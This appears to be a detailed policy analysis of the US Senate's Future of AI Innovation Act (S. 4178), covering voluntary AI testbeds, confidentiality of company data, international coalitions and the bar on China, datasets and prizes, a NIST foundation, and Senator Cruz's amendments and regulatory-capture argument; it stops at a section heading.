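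The company could choose what to share, because Section 102 would not have required anyone to disclose any information, including trade secrets and confidential business information. It might let the testers question the finished model but refuse to provide a version without safety filters or the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it responds. If the model then did not answer the biologists' questions, they might not be able to tell whether it was unable to answer or its safety filters had blocked the answer. NIST and the Energy Department could have asked for better access as a condition of the test, but the company could have declined to take part.

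If the biologists found that the model gave dangerous help, the bill would not have required the company to fix the model, delay its release or warn anyone, and it would not have given NIST any new power to stop the release. The company might well have acted anyway, because it had volunteered for the test and now knew of a danger that could harm its customers and its reputation. But companies that care less about such dangers have less reason to volunteer. The Future of Life Institute also warned that the program's voluntary nature might limit participation.

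A stricter bill from Thune and Klobuchar, under consideration that summer, would have required organizations with "critical-impact" AI systems to certify that they complied with testing standards set by the Commerce Department. Some violators would have faced civil penalties. The Congressional Budget Office counted that bill's requirements as private-sector mandates but found no such mandates in S. 4178. Cantwell was still interested in a federal role in testing two years later, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

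### Who could see the company's information

Section 22B of the reported text protected confidential material that companies gave the AI Safety Institute, and section 102 protected what they gave the testbed program. Both sections exempted the material from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records, and limited access to it within the government.

A good argument for such protection in a voluntary program is that a company has little reason to show the government an unreleased model if a competitor can get the details with a records request. Even the Future of Life Institute, which wanted stronger testing, thought the exemption appropriate for this reason.

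The bill would have protected whatever information the company "deemed" confidential, without requiring an official to agree. The Freedom of Information Act already exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, but an agency decides whether a record qualifies, and a court can review that decision.

The access limit would not clearly have covered the results of the biological test. It applied to confidential content that the company had "voluntarily provided," and although the company provided the model, the government's biologists wrote the results. The public-records exemption did not include the words "voluntarily provided," so a company could have argued that a government report on its model was confidential content and that the public had no right to see it.

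The two sections also differed on who could see the material. Section 22B allowed access only to the company and the AI Safety Institute, which, read literally, excluded the rest of NIST. Section 102, in the U.S. Senate's official print, limited access to the company and "the Institute," which it defined as NIST. Neither list included the Energy Department.

This clause is at least workable in section 22B, since the institute could do its own tests, but it makes little sense in section 102. The secretary of energy was to run that program jointly, and the Energy Department's scientists might be the only people qualified to carry out the biological test. If the company marked its model and technical documents as confidential, the clause would have kept those scientists from seeing them.

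This was probably a drafting mistake. Another clause let the head of NIST and the secretary of energy release aggregated information from the program, which they could hardly do together if only NIST had the underlying material. The introduced text defined "the Institute" as the AI Safety Institute and did not limit access. The drafters may have copied the limit from section 22B and changed the definition without noticing the effect on the Energy Department. The company could have avoided the limit by leaving the material unmarked, or NIST could have argued that laboratory staff were working on its behalf. Adding the Energy Department to the clause limiting access would have been much safer.

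The clause also limited what NIST could share with other agencies. If the test suggested that the model could help terrorists make a pathogen, the Defense and Homeland Security departments would want the details. NIST could have given them "aggregated, deidentified information," but the clause had no exception for a threat to national security. NIST might also have been able to share the results, if those did not count as the company's content. The Future of Life Institute asked for an explicit exception. That seems right, because an official who has just learned of a serious danger should not have to work out whether a summary of it belongs to the company.

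The group also wanted a definition of "deidentified" that covered information about users but not the names and version numbers of models. A company would probably have preferred the opposite. Because only a few companies made the most advanced models, figures that hid every model's identity might have been too general to use, while more detailed figures might have revealed which models they described.

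### The seven-year limit

The testbed program would have ended seven years after the bill became law. NIST and the Energy Department would have had up to a year to start it, so testing might have lasted only about six years. Their evaluation would have been due three years after the program started, early enough for Congress to consider an extension.

The sunset applied to "the requirements of this section" as well as to the programs. Read literally, it would also have ended the limit on access to confidential material, which was one of those requirements. A company that volunteered a model in the sixth year could have lost that protection about a year later, while the government still held its documents. Section 22B had no such end date, and the ordinary exemption for trade secrets would have remained, but a careful company would have wanted a contract that protected its material for longer.

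## International coalitions, public data, prizes and regulatory barriers

Shared standards help companies most when other countries use them too, so S. 4178 also directed federal agencies to work on AI standards with other governments. Its remaining provisions covered regulations that hold back AI, government data, prizes, and a nonprofit foundation to raise money for NIST.

### Coalitions with like-minded governments

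Section 111 of the introduced text directed the secretaries of commerce and state and the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to seek a coalition with "like-minded" governments. Its members were to cooperate on AI innovation, coordinate their standards and promote common ones. They were also to develop what governments would need for "coherent global application of artificial intelligence safety standards," including agreements to share information where appropriate.

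The reported text, in the official print from the U.S. Congress, would have directed the head of NIST to seek coalitions that would support standards led by the private sector and encourage international bodies to adopt technical standards developed in the United States. It no longer included the language about applying safety standards. Coalition members would also have worked together on AI research, sharing data, expertise and resources. Governments would still have set up arrangements with one another, but only to support these aims.

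This brought section 111 closer to usual American practice, in which private organizations write most technical standards and federal agencies take part alongside companies. Companies know their own systems better than officials do, but they have less reason to write standards for harms that mostly affect people who are not their customers. Under the introduced text, a coalition of governments could have pressed for such standards, but the reported text no longer included that in the coalition's work.

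Both versions limited who could join. Partner countries needed:

- a high level of scientific and technological advancement
- sufficient intellectual property protections, safety standards and ways of managing risk
- research security measures and export controls

Safety standards remained a condition of joining the coalition, even though coordinating them was no longer one of its purposes. The bill left officials to decide what was "sufficient." Many poorer countries would not have met the requirement for scientific advancement, but the reported text let the government work with emerging economies separately.

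The criteria also had to support the World Trade Organization's principles for international standards, which include openness and decisions by consensus. Promoting American standards is compatible with these principles if the American proposals are chosen on their merits. A partner government might still have questioned joining a coalition that favored one member's standards.

The committee dropped section 112, which would have required NSF to support AI research with other countries. It appears to be the only provision the sponsors had specifically attributed to the National AI Advisory Committee. International research remained one of the coalitions' purposes, but the bill no longer required NSF to support it.

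### The bar on China

An amendment from Ted Budd, which the committee labeled Budd 2, made China ineligible for these coalitions until it met a condition that had nothing to do with AI. The process had two steps:

1. The US Trade Representative would have had to determine that China had come into compliance with the commitments it made when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO). The determination had to appear in an annual report that Congress has required since 2000.
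2. The secretaries of commerce, energy and state and an official called "the Director" would then have had to send Congress a joint report. It had to justify cooperation with China on national security grounds and assess the risks, including the loss of sensitive technology. It also had to explain how the officials would deal with human rights concerns and how well they could monitor China's promises.

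The reported text of section 111 does not identify "the Director." The term meant the head of OSTP in the introduced text, and the drafters probably forgot to carry the definition over.

The amendment did not set a deadline for the joint report or give Congress a vote on it. Read literally, the amendment would have made China eligible as soon as the trade representative made the finding, before Congress had seen any justification. China would still have had to meet the ordinary criteria for partners, and the United States could have declined to invite it.

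The best reason for the bar is that coalition members would have shared data, expertise and resources, and Congress had grounds to doubt that China would keep its side of an agreement. The trade representative's office has called China's record of meeting its WTO obligations "poor" and accused it of "violating, disregarding and evading WTO rules," according to *China, Not U.S., Is Pursuing Trade Decoupling, USTR Says*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A fixed rule would also have been harder to get around than a case-by-case judgment, because an administration that wanted a diplomatic success could not have waived it.

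But WTO compliance is a poor test of whether a country can be trusted on AI. According to the same summary, the trade office attributes most of the harm that China does to other members to its state-led economic system, and only a small part to breaches of existing rules. China could therefore have complied with the rules and still been a bad partner. It could also have been willing to cooperate on AI accidents but remained ineligible because of a dispute over, for example, farm subsidies.

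In practice, the condition would have worked much like a permanent ban. When the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) released its 2024 report on China's WTO compliance, it noted that the report was the 22nd in the series. It released another, *2025 Report to Congress on China’s WTO Compliance* (2026), in March 2026. That October, a senior US trade official was still accusing Beijing of targeting entire industries for global dominance, according to The Star's *US criticises China’s WTO compliance as industry groups mount complaints* (2026).

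The Future of Life Institute accepted the security concerns as legitimate but objected to the exclusion. It argued that effective safety measures needed coordination among all the major countries developing AI, and that the exclusion could impede technical cooperation on safety standards. It preferred to let the head of the AI Safety Institute decide when talks with China on critical safety issues would be safe and useful to both sides.

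The group also argued that information was already flowing out of the United States, because US companies published most of the open models, which anyone can download. Collaboration might then have given the United States something in return. This argument later weakened, because by late 2026 the best open models were Chinese.

Its main objection is right that the amendment was rigid but probably overstates the effect. The bar covered only coalitions under section 111, so NIST could still have held separate technical talks with Chinese officials, although some at NIST might have avoided them for fear of Congress's reaction. American companies could also have kept working alongside Chinese ones in international standards bodies, because section 111 protected their right to take part.

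China was also unlikely to become a member even without the amendment. Partners had to be like-minded and to coordinate export controls, which the United States was using to keep advanced AI chips out of China. After the substitute dropped the aim of coordinating safety standards, the coalition would also have been less suited to the cooperation that the Future of Life Institute wanted.

### A report on regulatory barriers

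Section 121 would have required the comptroller general, who heads the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the agency that audits federal programs for Congress, to report to Congress within a year of the bill becoming law. GAO was to identify significant examples of federal laws and regulations that directly affect AI innovation, including the ability of companies of all sizes to compete. It was also to evaluate how well the government was adopting AI and recommend ways to speed up innovation. GAO could not have changed any rule, so any effect would have depended on Congress or the agencies acting on its recommendations.

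GAO also had to consider the effect of voluntary standards that the government had helped to develop. The sponsors presented such standards as an aid to innovation, but this clause allowed for the possibility that they hinder it. For instance, a small company might struggle if its customers insisted on a voluntary test that only large competitors could afford.

Under the introduced text, GAO would also have assessed the difficulties agencies face in enforcing the laws it identified. The committee removed this requirement, which was a loss. An agency may be unable to apply an old rule to AI because the rule assumes that a human makes each decision. Such a rule can burden honest companies without protecting the public, and enforcement officials are often the first to notice.

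Without that item, the report would have covered mainly rules that slow AI down. The Future of Life Institute thought the study valuable but wanted it to cover insufficient regulation as well. That would have made it more useful to Congress, because a legislator deciding whether to repeal a rule needs to know what protections would remain. The heading of section 121 referred to identifying "risks and obstacles," but the list of contents did not include the risks of AI.

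### From duties to options in data and prizes

Title II covered ways the government could directly speed up AI development. The introduced text required agencies to pay for datasets and run competitions. The committee kept most of the planning and reporting requirements but made the spending optional.

| Subject | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| List of 20 priority datasets | Required | Required |
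| Support for creating or improving them | Agencies must offer grants or other incentives if money is available | An interagency committee may set up initiatives |
| Prize competitions or similar investments | Agencies on the interagency committee must set up at least one if money is available | Commerce, Transportation and NSF may set them up if money is available |
| Minimum number | Three, announced within a year of the list of priorities | None |
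| End date for the prize program | None | Five years after enactment |
| GAO studies of prize competitions | None | Two |

Section 201 was based on the idea that useful government data is often in a poor state for training AI. For example, an agency may hold decades of crop or weather records in inconsistent formats. OSTP was to work with other agencies, take public comments on which data to create or improve, and then choose 20 datasets. It had to favor data that would help new AI systems in the public interest and that private companies were unlikely to pay for. It also had to consider whether the data represented the whole US population and whether releasing it could threaten national security.

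The Senate Commerce Committee's April section-by-section summary, *The Future of AI Innovation Act of 2024*, described section 201 as directing agencies to fund this work. After the markup, agencies could have left every dataset unchanged even if OSTP published its list of 20. The reported text still required a report within a year on the lessons learned in developing the datasets, although it did not require anyone to develop them.

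The amended bill required federal agencies to list any dataset they created or improved under section 201 in their public data inventories. The introduced version had only allowed agencies to share such datasets with an NSF pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data.

The reported text also banned agencies from sharing data with countries whose conduct the commerce secretary considered harmful to US security or foreign policy. The original text had only required agencies to limit such sharing. But the datasets were supposed to be public, and an agency cannot easily post a file for everyone and keep a foreign government from downloading it. The ban makes more sense for data that agencies share privately, so the requirement to consider security before choosing a dataset was probably the more effective protection.

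Section 202 concerned "grand challenges," which are prize competitions for solving a specific, measurable problem. A prize lets the government pay for a result without choosing in advance who should do the work. Suggested subjects ranged from chip design and advanced manufacturing to ship navigation and fentanyl detection, and both versions included "safety and controls" for AI applications. The committee added several more:

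- explaining how AI systems reach their outputs, including by studying their internal workings
- AI for scientific research
- protecting AI models and algorithms from theft and attack
- updating old government and infrastructure software that few people still understand

These were only suggestions. The introduced text required the president, acting through OSTP, to ensure that agencies announced at least three prize competitions or similar investments within a year of the list of priorities. The committee removed that requirement, and the reported text allowed three agencies to run competitions but set no minimum.

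Making the agencies' duties to fund datasets and hold competitions optional would have had a limited effect, because those duties had always depended on appropriations. An agency with no money for prizes would not have held a competition under either version. An agency with money would have had to act under the introduced text, but could have spent the money on something else under the reported text.

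The committee also added rules for any competitions held. Winning companies had to be incorporated and based mainly in the United States, and individual winners had to be citizens or permanent residents. OSTP had to publish a clear problem statement and measures of success for each challenge. This last requirement is sensible, since a badly specified prize can reward work that solves the wrong problem.

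GAO would have studied whether prizes had produced technology that would not otherwise exist, and whether grants or contracts would have worked as well. Those are the right questions, but the first study's findings were due 18 months after enactment, only six months after the deadline for starting the program. The second study was to cover competitions under "section 5108" of an earlier AI law, but the bill had numbered the new section as 5107.

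### A foundation to support NIST

The Young 1 amendment, by contrast, added section 303, which would have required NIST to set up a nonprofit corporation called the Foundation for Standards and Metrology (metrology is the science of measurement). The foundation was to support all of NIST's work, not just its work on AI.

Todd Young had already proposed the foundation in a separate bill, the EPIC Act, U.S. Congress' *S. 4639* (2024). Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced it on July 8, 2024, with Young, Hickenlooper and the Nebraska Republican Deb Fischer. The sponsors wanted to use private funding to promote American innovation and competitiveness, according to the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Create Foundation* (2024).

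The House Science Committee had approved a companion bill in June. Its supporters argued that Congress was underfunding NIST, as Brazille reported in *Effort to Create Fundraising Arm for NIST Advances in House* (2024). NIST's base budget had fallen by 8 percent that year, to $1.16 billion. The four most recent former directors of NIST endorsed the bill. Other federal agencies already had 12 similar foundations.

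A foundation appealed for AI work mainly because it could act quickly and offer competitive pay. It can raise money outside the annual budget and is free of many federal rules on hiring and purchasing. *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency’s AI Mandate*, a proposal from the science policy group Federation of American Scientists, suggested using one to pay for competitive fellowships and quick evaluations of new AI systems. It cited the foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had raised $2.2 billion since 1995. Public health has attracted donors for much longer than measurement science, so the NIST foundation would probably have raised far less, at least at first.

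A board of 11 unpaid voting members would have run the foundation. NIST was to choose the first members from a list requested from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, and the board would have filled later vacancies itself. Members had to come from a range of backgrounds, such as universities, companies, standards bodies and charities. NIST's director would have sat on the board without a vote, and no Commerce Department employee could have been a voting member. Half of the first members were to serve four years and half five, although a board of 11 cannot be split evenly.

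Starting in fiscal year 2025, NIST could have transferred between $500,000 and $1.25 million a year to the foundation from the amounts Congress had already authorized for NIST. The bill provided that the director "may transfer" the money, so the minimum applied only if NIST chose to contribute. The maximum was about 0.1 percent of NIST's 2024 base budget, enough to pay a small staff while the foundation looked for donors. Within a year, the foundation would have had to produce a plan to support itself financially within the next five years.

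The danger is that donors would include companies with a stake in NIST's work. An AI developer could pay for a benchmark that NIST would later use to assess that developer's models. The company could favor tests on which its models did well, without falsifying anything.

Other agencies' foundations have faced similar accusations. The Federation of American Scientists cited allegations that the National Football League tried to influence who would conduct a brain disease study it was funding through the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. It also cited Coca-Cola's donations to the CDC's foundation to support research on obesity and diet. Both examples came from the Congressional Research Service's *Agency-Related Nonprofit Research Foundations and Corporations* (2019), which also noted that such foundations are generally exempt from the laws that keep federal agencies accountable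 and transparent.

Section 303 had several protections against this. The foundation had to publish an annual report naming its donors and any restrictions they had placed on their gifts. Board members and staff could not take part in deliberations on matters that would affect their own financial interests or those of their relatives or organizations in which they had an interest. The foundation could not accept money from foreign countries or entities "of concern," a looser rule than the introduced text's ban on gifts to the AI Safety Institute from any foreign government.

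The rule on what donors could ask for was the weak point. It required the board to set "appropriate limits" on donors' power to decide how the foundation used their money, but the bill did not say what those limits should be. The Federation of American Scientists wanted a stricter rule, under which a donation could not buy a focus on a particular project and donors would have no say in managing one. The rule on deliberations applied only to the foundation's own people, so a company with no one on the board could still have offered money for a benchmark it liked.

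The Future of Life Institute supported the foundation in principle but feared "corporate capture" of the AI Safety Institute. It wanted private money to pay only for research that added to the institute's own work, under significant oversight. It also wanted the bill to say that Congress would not consider donations when setting the institute's budget. The concern about the budget was reasonable, since a shortage of public money was the supporters' main argument for the foundation, and appropriators might have treated successful fundraising as a reason to cut further. But the clause would have been hard to enforce, because later Congresses could have reduced the budget without giving a reason.

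The EPIC Act did not become law in 2024 either. Its sponsors reintroduced it in both chambers in the next Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan bill to foster public-private partnerships for NIST reintroduced in House, Senate*.

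## Senator Cruz's case against the bill and the amendments that failed

Ted Cruz's concern about corporate influence went well beyond donations to a foundation. His opening statement at the markup, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, described a cycle in which wealthy AI entrepreneurs exaggerate how dangerous their products are and ask the government to step in. Their companies place former employees in the executive branch and Congress, where they write frameworks and bills on using AI responsibly. The companies then applaud the new bureaucracy, which protects them from competitors. Cruz called this regulatory capture, meaning that an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

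In a video of the debate published by Forbes, Cruz connected this to S. 4178. President Biden's order had put NIST in charge of guidance for other agencies and private industry. Cruz said the bill "codifies a radical AI safety institute" and would let the institute make NIST's risk framework the standard for regulating AI. Companies would then face audits and have to certify their compliance, he said.

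The bill expressly gave NIST no new power to enforce its guidance, but this argument does not depend on such power. A regulator or state legislature could treat the guidance as the standard for responsible conduct, and a company that ignored it would then be taking a legal risk. A statute would also be harder to undo than the order, which a new president could revoke in a day without Congress.

Cruz favored "incremental and targeted" AI legislation and gave his own TAKE IT DOWN Act as an example. That act, which became law in May 2025, requires online platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images on request. Unlike S. 4178, it put a legal duty on companies. His position was consistent in that he wanted Congress to write narrow duties itself rather than leave an agency to produce open-ended guidance that others might later enforce.

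### The three roll calls

Amy Klobuchar moved to approve the bill with the amendments the committee had already accepted, including two from Cruz. Cruz then called up three more amendments, and the committee rejected each in a roll call vote.

| Amendment | What it would have done | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz 1 | Barred compulsory environmental impact assessments and climate analyses of AI | 12 | 14 |
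| Cruz 3 | Rescinded Executive Order 14110 | 12 | 14 |
| Cruz 10 | Blocked agencies' agreements with foreign governments on regulating private AI until both houses of Congress approved them | 11 | 15 |

Cruz 1 responded to NIST's new guidance on generative AI, which lists environmental impacts among the technology's risks. Cruz said there was little doubt that developers would have to assess those impacts. He also thought any use of AI might fall under the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major actions.

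The bill did not require any of this. Section 22B mentions neither NIST's risk framework nor environmental effects, and the environmental law applies to the actions of federal agencies, not to a private company's decision to train or use a model. An agency that funded a data center might have to study the environmental effects, but that was already true without S. 4178.

Cantwell did not answer the environmental point but replied that standards written jointly by government and industry were the main reason the United States led in innovation. She also mentioned a letter in favor of authorizing the institute, which both the consumer group Public Knowledge and the software company Palantir had backed.

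Better evidence against Cruz's prediction came later in the meeting. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an amendment to the VET AI Act that would have NIST convene a consortium to measure AI's environmental impacts and let developers report theirs voluntarily. Hickenlooper, a fellow Democrat, opposed it because it did not yet have bipartisan support, and Markey withdrew it, admitting that he lacked the votes. The committee would not pass even voluntary reporting, so it was a long way from requiring assessments. But Markey also argued that NIST's framework should include climate change among its risks, so Cruz had not invented the demand.

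Cruz 3 would have repealed the order. Cruz contrasted the order with the Clinton administration's light regulation of the early internet, which he credited for the American economy growing faster than Europe's. MeriTalk reported that the Republican platform adopted that month also promised repeal. Cruz predicted that Donald Trump would rescind the order on the first day of a new presidency, and Trump did so in January 2025.

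In July 2024, repeal through S. 4178 was unlikely because Biden was still president and would have had to sign a bill repealing his own order, unless Congress could override a veto. The amendment was more useful for putting senators' positions on record.

Cantwell objected that, apart from Cruz's amendment, the order was "not in any of the legislation before us today." That was not quite right, because both versions in the U.S. Senate's print cite the order in section 201, which allows agencies to share datasets with a research program that NSF set up under the order. The citation is minor, since it covers "any successor program" and gives the order no new force.

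She then defended the order, saying the administration should move quickly on AI because companies were already using people's personal information to charge them higher prices. She also wanted agencies to cooperate on better forecasts of storms and fires. These arguments for keeping the order made her claim that it had nothing to do with the bill less persuasive.

Cruz presented Cruz 10 as a way to make agencies notify Congress of their agreements, but the text he read out went much further. It would have kept any agreement with a foreign government about overseeing or regulating private companies' AI from taking effect until both houses passed a joint resolution approving it, so Congress could have blocked an agreement by doing nothing.

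Cantwell answered that such agreements were nonbinding and that the United States should promote its ideas among allies. She asked why the Commerce Department should need a vote in Congress to study testbeds for composite materials with Japan. But the amendment covered only agreements on regulation and oversight, so it probably would not have applied to her example.

An agreement between the American and British AI safety institutes would have been a harder case, because testing a company's model can be either research or oversight. Cruz complained that the government had released almost no details of the agreement the institutes had signed. His complaint was fair, but requiring the government to publish such agreements would have addressed it without giving Congress a veto.

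Young was the only Republican to vote against Cruz 10, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO*. He did not explain his vote during the debate, but he most likely opposed the amendment because it could have slowed the work with allied governments that his own bill called for.

DLA Piper described two other Cruz proposals. One would have stopped the president from regulating or overseeing the AI industry "unless explicitly authorized by an Act of Congress," and the other would have removed the institute from the bill. The committee did not vote separately on either. The proposal on presidential power fit Cruz's argument better than the amendments he called up, because it would have kept the executive branch from turning guidance into rules without authorization from Congress.

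Cruz also lost a 14 to 12 vote on an amendment to the CREATE AI Act. The amendment would have kept agencies from putting taxpayers' data into the planned research resource without the taxpayers' written consent.

### Republicans who backed the bill and opposed the order

Young and Wicker, both sponsors of S. 4178, voted to rescind the order minutes before the committee approved the bill. Every Republican who took part in that vote supported repeal. JD Vance of Ohio, by then Trump's running mate, was absent and had left no proxy.

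The two votes are compatible, because a senator could dislike the order's reach and still want a federal office that wrote voluntary standards. The order gave instructions to most of the federal government and required some companies to report on their largest models. The bill put no requirements on companies, as Cantwell pointed out at the start of the meeting.

Republican sponsors also kept supporting the bill after the vote. *Commerce Committee Passes Blackburn, Cantwell, Young Bipartisan Bill* (2024), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, promoted it eight days later and named the institute, which Blackburn's own comments in April had not done. Senator Todd Young reintroduced the bill in February 2026, according to his office's *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026). The order had ended a year earlier, so preserving it cannot have been his aim.

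### How much of the order the bill would have codified

Cruz claimed that the bill would write the order's instructions to NIST into law, a claim that can be checked against the text. The table covers the main tasks the order gave to NIST, or to the Commerce Department in areas where NIST did the work.

| Task in the order | Introduced text | Reported text |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the AI Risk Management Framework for generative AI | Required | Not listed |
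| Companion to the Secure Software Development Framework | Required | Not listed |
| Guidance and benchmarks for evaluating AI capabilities, especially harmful ones | Guidelines, metrics and benchmarks, plus regular capability evaluations | Metrics and methodologies for testing AI |
| Guidelines for red-teaming | Align such guidelines with allies | Support red-teaming |
| Testing environments, with the Energy Department and NSF | Required | Required |
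| Methods for detecting and labeling AI-generated content | Voluntary guidelines | Voluntary guidelines |
| Guidelines on a statistical method of protecting privacy | General guidelines on privacy rights | Not listed |
| Work with allies on international standards | Coalition of governments | Coalition to support standards led by the private sector |

Cruz had a good case against the April text, which followed the order closely. But by the time he made it, the sponsors had dropped or loosened much of what he objected to.

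NIST had already published both companion documents, so the deletions would not have undone any work. Its power to write such guidance came from section 22A of the NIST Act, which predates Biden's presidency, and neither repealing the order nor rejecting S. 4178 would have taken that power away.

The bill would have made the institute and its consortium permanent, so even a president who had campaigned against the order would have had to keep them. Cruz was right that the bill would entrench something, but that was a standards office with some of the order's tasks, and most of the order lay outside that office.

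The institute also survived without the bill. In June 2026 Congress still had not formally authorized it, FedScoop reported, but it was testing developers' models before release for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

### Whether voluntary guidance becomes binding

The order itself contained the best evidence for this part of Cruz's argument, though he did not mention it. It directed the Department of Homeland Security to incorporate NIST's risk framework into safety guidelines for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. Agencies with authority over that infrastructure were then to take steps to "mandate such guidelines," in whole or in part. This was an explicit plan to turn voluntary guidance into regulation. Homeland Security published the guidelines in April 2024, and Trump revoked the order less than nine months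 later.

State legislatures have also given NIST's work legal weight. In May 2024, ten weeks before the markup, Colorado enacted a law on AI systems that influence important decisions such as hiring and lending. A company accused by the state of violating the law could cite its use of NIST's framework as part of its defense. The state later delayed the law's start date, originally February 2026.

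Texas, which Cruz represents, passed an AI law that took effect on January 1, 2026. Under the law, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can avoid liability if it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI guidance or another recognized framework. Cruz had attacked the NIST guidance at the markup for treating misinformation and environmental impacts as risks.

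Neither state's defense makes NIST's framework compulsory. A company can follow a different framework, or obey the law and never need a defense. Many companies probably welcome a known way to reduce their legal risk. Still, the framework is no longer just advice, because following it can determine whether a company pays a penalty, so lawyers will tell their clients to use it.

NIST's cybersecurity framework is the most useful precedent, and it supports both sides' arguments. NIST published it in 2014 as voluntary guidance. In 2017 Trump ordered federal agencies to use it, but it remained voluntary for most private companies.

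Cruz was therefore right that voluntary guidance can become binding. In all these cases, though, a president or a legislature made it binding without needing S. 4178. The bill might have produced more guidance for others to adopt, and a statutory basis might have given the institute more authority with them. Those effects seem small next to what NIST's existing work had already made possible. Rejecting the bill was a weaker protection against the danger Cruz described than a law restricting how agencies could use NIST's guidance would have been.

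The question returned under a Republican president when Trump signed an order on June 2, 2026, creating a voluntary process for the government to review advanced AI models before release. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the process as voluntary in form but with "mandatory implications," because it included classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a review period managed by the government. PBS reported that the government would have 30 days to review a system, less than some in the industry had expected.

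The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval of AI models, as Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* noted. A developer may still find it hard to refuse a review the president has requested, particularly if it wants government contracts. Cruz feared this kind of pressure, but it came from the White House, and Congress had not passed S. 4178.

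### What large companies stood to gain

Cruz did not name a company that had captured the institute or a clause in the bill that would have let one do so. His description of the institute as "run by White House political officials and members of big tech" was exaggerated but had some basis. Elizabeth Kelly, its director, had been an economic policy adviser in the Biden White House, and Paul Christiano, its head of safety, had once worked at OpenAI. The bill would not have guaranteed that either of them kept their job.

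Cruz could have drawn a stronger case from the bill's text than the one he made in his speech. As introduced, the bill directed the institute to promote voluntary standards that varied with a company's size, its role and the risks of its system. It also gave the institute the mission of helping companies of all sizes thrive. Section 22B has neither provision. Small developers would still have had a claim to a place in the consortium, which had to include companies of all sizes, but the institute would have had no duty to make its best practices affordable for them.

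Cruz also predicted that AI regulation would enrich "the consultant and contractor class." Section 102 listed developing a "third-party ecosystem," meaning a market of independent organizations that test AI, among the testbed program's aims. Those organizations would have gained customers if testing became common. But they would also have given buyers an alternative to trusting a large developer's claims about its own product, which is one of the few checks on such companies that does not require a regulator.

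Large companies benefit most from rules that are compulsory and expensive to follow, because they can spread the cost over more sales. Free, voluntary guidance gives them much less of an advantage. The capture argument is therefore only as strong as the argument that the guidance would become binding, and it is strongest where a customer or a state requires a costly NIST practice as a condition of doing business.

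## The adopted amendments and the dispute over equity policies

Cruz lost all three of his roll calls on S. 4178, but two of his other amendments were among the nine that the committee adopted.

| Amendment | Sponsor | Effect | Place in the reported text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budd 1 and Budd 3 | Ted Budd (R) | Probably barred foreign-controlled entities from the AI Safety Institute's resources | Section 101 |
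| Budd 2, as modified | Ted Budd (R) | Barred China from the AI coalitions until it met a trade condition | Section 111 |
| Cruz 4 | Ted Cruz (R) | Banned federal AI policies that promote any of 13 concepts | Section 304 |
| Cruz 5 | Ted Cruz (R) | Required certifications and yearly audits of non-government staff | Section 305 |
| Schatz 3 | Brian Schatz (D) | Added energy storage and optimization to the materials science work | Section 103 |
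| Schatz 4, as modified | Brian Schatz (D) | Added three subjects for prize competitions, including the inner workings of AI systems | Section 202 |
| Schatz 6 | Brian Schatz (D) | Added coordination with other federal open data efforts | Section 201 |
| Young 1 | Todd Young (R) | Created a foundation to support NIST | Section 303 |

The entry for Budd 1 and Budd 3 is an inference, because the motion to approve the bill identified amendments only by number. The ban on foreign-controlled entities is in the reported text but not in the U.S. Senate's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2024), the version Cantwell and Young brought to the markup. None of the other seven amendments accounts for it.

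Schatz's amendments were small, and one inserted only five words. Cruz 4 was much broader because it covered the AI policies of every federal agency.

### One voice vote for nine amendments

Amy Klobuchar listed all nine amendments in a single motion, which also covered the substitute and final approval of the bill. The committee therefore never voted on the nine separately. After the roll calls on Cruz's three failed amendments, Cantwell put the motion to a voice vote and declared it approved.

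About 18 minutes passed between the motion and the vote, according to the Forbes video. Senators spent that time on the amendments that failed, and nobody mentioned Cruz 4 or Cruz 5. The vote does not show where any individual senator stood on Cruz 4, because a senator who wanted the institute but disliked the amendment would still have called out "aye".

This was a normal way to handle amendments that the chair had agreed to accept. Klobuchar's motions on other AI bills that morning included four Cruz amendments to the VET AI Act and one to the CREATE AI Act. But any senator could have asked for a separate vote on Cruz 4, and the Democrats had enough votes to defeat it. Judging by the roll calls the committee did hold, it would probably have failed 14 to 12.

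### Nine concepts from a 2020 order

Section 304, the text of Cruz 4, gave the president seven days after enactment to issue a "technology directive" through the White House science office, OSTP. The directive had to prohibit any action, rule, policy or guidance by a federal agency that would "require, recommend, promote, or encourage" any of 13 concepts.

The directive in section 304 restricted federal agencies, not AI systems or the companies that make them. IT Brew, a technology news site, incorrectly described it as barring generative AI from promoting certain ideas.

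Nine of the concepts are about race and sex in general and do not mention AI. They include the ideas that:

- one race or sex is inherently superior to another
- the United States is fundamentally racist or sexist
- people are responsible for what others of their race or sex did in the past
- meritocracy is racist or sexist

Section 304 took its nine concepts from the list of "divisive concepts" in Executive Order 13950, which President Trump signed in September 2020. It kept them in the same order, with only small changes in wording.

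The 2020 order mainly restricted what the armed forces, federal agencies, contractors and some grant recipients could teach their staff in training. A federal court blocked the parts on contractors and grant recipients that December, partly because they probably violated freedom of speech, and President Biden revoked the order in January 2021. Section 304 would have been easier to defend against a free speech challenge because it limited only what the government itself required or recommended.

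Banning the promotion of these nine concepts would have had little effect on AI policy, because agencies do not normally publish AI guidance on whether one race is superior to another. The most relevant concept is that a person should "receive adverse treatment solely or partly because of his or her race or sex." A ban on promoting it would have kept an agency from advising banks to set a higher credit standard for one race than for another, which civil rights law already forbids banks to do.

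### Four concepts about AI

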